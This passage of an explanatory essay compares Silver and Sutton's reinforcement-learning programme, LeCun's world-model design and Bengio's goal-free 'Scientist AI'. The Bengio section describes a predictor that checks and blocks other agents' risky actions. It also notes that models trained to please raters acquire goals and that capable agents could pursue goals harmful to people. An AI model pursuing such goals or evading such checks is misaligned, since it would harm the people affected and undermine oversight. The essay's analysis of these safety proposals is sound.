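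The rewards would still serve a person's goals. If a user asks for help getting fitter, for example, a network could combine the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps into a reward, then adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. Silver and Sutton think this would let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did much harm, but they don't claim it guarantees good behaviour.

In Silver and Sutton's history of the field, agents of the 2010s learned to play games extremely well but didn't progress from simulators, with their precise rewards, to the messy real world. Language models offered much greater breadth, so researchers turned to them and neglected ideas such as exploration and world models. OpenAI's 2022 method for training on human feedback trained a value function as part of PPO, so Silver and Sutton overstate the change when they say that such training "side-stepped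 the need for value functions". They are right that it covered only short conversations and relied on a person's judgement instead of measuring long-term effects.

Silver and Sutton's programme leaves more room for language models than Sutton's interview with Patel suggests. In a footnote, they count adapting to feedback within the context window as trial-and-error learning. They also say that an agent could use a language model to choose actions while planning, or to simulate and judge the results.

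Their main recent example is AlphaProof. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a program for geometry problems, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated a hundred million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. But DeepMind describes AlphaProof as combining a pretrained language model with the AlphaZero algorithm, so it is strong evidence for learning from experience and no evidence for leaving out language models. The paper reports no new experiments.

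#### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes a stricter position. In Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, one of his investors describes the method as "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". Silver says he wants to create an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. Before he left DeepMind, he had also played a central role in building Google's Gemini language models, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

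This makes the company the clearest test so far of the claim about the starting point, and it has the resources to carry out that test. Its first funding round reportedly raised €937 million from investors that included Nvidia, Google and British public institutions (FrenchWeb, *Reinforcement learning vs LLM, INEFFABLE INTELLIGENCE lève 937 millions d’euros*). In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). By September it was valued at $5 billion and had hired six more people with the title of cofounder (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*).

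These announcements concern money, computers and staff, not research results. The funding shows that some investors consider the approach worth a large bet, but not that they expect it to beat language models, since Google is paying for both. FrenchWeb lists three unsolved problems: making environments rich enough to learn from, paying for the exploration, and keeping training stable at large scale. The first is especially awkward for a company that wants to avoid human data, because people would have to put a great deal of knowledge into a hospital simulator, while a chess simulator needs only the rules.

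#### Oak Lab

Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to pursue his OaK design. They call synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's summary of their podcast interview. Sutton complained to Patel about catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills. In the podcast interview, he called it "totally curable" with the ideas behind the continual backpropagation algorithm.

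The best published evidence for this algorithm concerns a related problem. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually lost the ability to learn anything new. In one experiment, a network had to tell apart two kinds of picture, then two others, and so on. Its accuracy on new pairs eventually fell to about the level of a much simpler network with no hidden layers. Continual backpropagation prevents this by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to new random values. The experiments showed that a network could keep learning new tasks, but they weren't designed to test whether it would remember earlier ones.

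This remedy is not specific to agents that learn from rewards. The pictures came with correct labels, as in ordinary supervised training, so developers could try it on a language model. If it worked, Sutton's group would have helped to remove one of his strongest objections to language models.

### LeCun's design

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, also thinks language models are the wrong basis for intelligent agents, but he disagrees with Sutton about what should replace them. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an agent with a world model, a cost module and a planner, which he calls the actor. Given the present state s₀, the planner looks for the actions that minimise the total predicted cost:

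C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where each s_(t+1) = f(s_t, a_t)

Here f is the world model and C is the cost of being in a state. The designer fixes part of the cost, which works much like hunger or pain. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. This is close to Sutton's agent, but it minimizes cost instead of maximizing reward, and its critic plays the role of the value function. In both, a designer supplies the basic goals.

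The main difference is in how the agent learns. LeCun wants it to learn mostly by watching and to use reinforcement learning as little as possible, because trial and error takes many attempts. His world models also predict a summary of the next scene instead of generating every detail. In a video of a windy street, no model can predict how each leaf will move, so trying wastes effort. The summary can leave out the leaves and keep the approaching car.

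Meta tested part of the design in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The team trained a model on over a million hours of video to predict summaries of missing parts, then trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict the effects of actions. To move an object, a robot arm chose the actions whose predicted result looked most like a picture of the goal, took a step and looked again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings 65 to 80 percent of the time. People supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, so the robot didn't choose its own subgoals in these tasks. The result supports planning with a world model, but the system is far from the complete agent LeCun described. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to continue this work.

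#### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun's best-known argument against language models is a short calculation, which he has used in talks since 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer has only a 0.7 percent chance of containing no errors. LeCun concluded that this problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

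The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the risk is the same at every token and that no mistake can be corrected. Most tokens in an answer involve no important choice. Mikhail Arbuzov and colleagues argued in 2025 that errors are concentrated in perhaps 5 to 10 percent of tokens. If only 25 of the 500 tokens carry the 1 percent risk, the answer is correct 78 percent of the time.

The ability to recover from errors makes an even larger difference. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and, once wrong, notices and corrects itself with probability 0.2 at each step. The share of time it spends off course levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or about 5 percent, however long the text becomes. Models trained on rewards often correct themselves, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

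Some evidence also supports LeCun. In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models long tasks made of very simple steps, and found that models were more likely to make a mistake when their context already contained mistakes. Making the model larger didn't fix this, but models that reasoned before each step largely avoided it. So errors can lead to more errors, but the problem seems to depend on how developers train and use the model.

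The argument also applies to LeCun's own design. A world model that predicts twenty steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, and small errors can grow in the same way. His planner limits this growth by observing the real world after each action and planning again. A language-model agent that reads the result of each command can do this too.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

Sutton considers a predictor's lack of goals a weakness, whereas Yoshua Bengio thinks it would make a system safer. Bengio worries that very capable agents could pursue goals that harm people. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on it.

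The system would have one part that generates theories that could explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. This resembles AIXI's predictor, without the rewards or the search for actions.

One intended use is to check the actions of other AI systems. Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files from a hospital's computers. The predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to a theory on which the files are duplicates, so deleting them would do harm only 0.1 percent of the time. It gives the remaining 0.1 to a theory on which another program still needs them, and deleting them would do harm half the time. The overall probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5 percent. If the hospital allows no more than 1 percent, the system blocks the deletion, even though the likeliest theory says it is safe. (These numbers are invented.)

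Bengio doesn't think that today's language models are safe just because they began as predictors. They learn to imitate people, who have goals, and developers then train them to please raters or complete tasks. He therefore wants to design and train a predictor specifically to have no goals. For example, it should answer questions about what is true instead of producing what a person would say. If this works, it will show that a predictor can be kept free of goals, but the care this requires suggests that predictors don't always stay that way by themselves.

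An older objection is that people will turn such a system into an agent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that only give advice will lose out to systems that act. For instance, a person who has to approve every trade is too slow to compete with a program that trades by itself. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to spend time thinking about.

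The history of language models since then fits the first part of this argument well. Developers gave the models tools, then rewarded them for completing tasks, and customers now pay for them to work with little supervision. This history means that a working Scientist AI would need laws or strong customer demand to keep people from attaching a goal and tools to it. It doesn't refute Bengio's proposal, which is about what can be built safely. The 2025 paper gives a plan and supporting arguments but doesn't demonstrate a complete system.

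### What surveys of researchers asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed the research community for its 2025 Presidential Panel report and received 475 responses, about two-thirds of them from people in universities. Of those who answered the question, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence.

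The question was about scaling up alone, so this figure is not a verdict against language models, though people often cite it as one. Someone who expects the best agents to combine a language model with continual learning, a world model or BDI could answer "very unlikely" and still reject all three claims in this dispute. Respondents chose to take part, and many work in parts of AI that get less attention and money because of language models, which may have influenced some answers. The survey also predates most of the agents described here.

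Another 2025 survey was more relevant to the divide between predictors and agents. Severin Field asked 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk and found that they fell into two broad groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", safety researchers' standard term for very different goals leading to the same intermediate aims, such as getting money. Experts who disagree about whether AI systems are agents may therefore not have read the same arguments. Neither survey asked whether progress in language models helps to build agents, or whether the best agents will start from language models.
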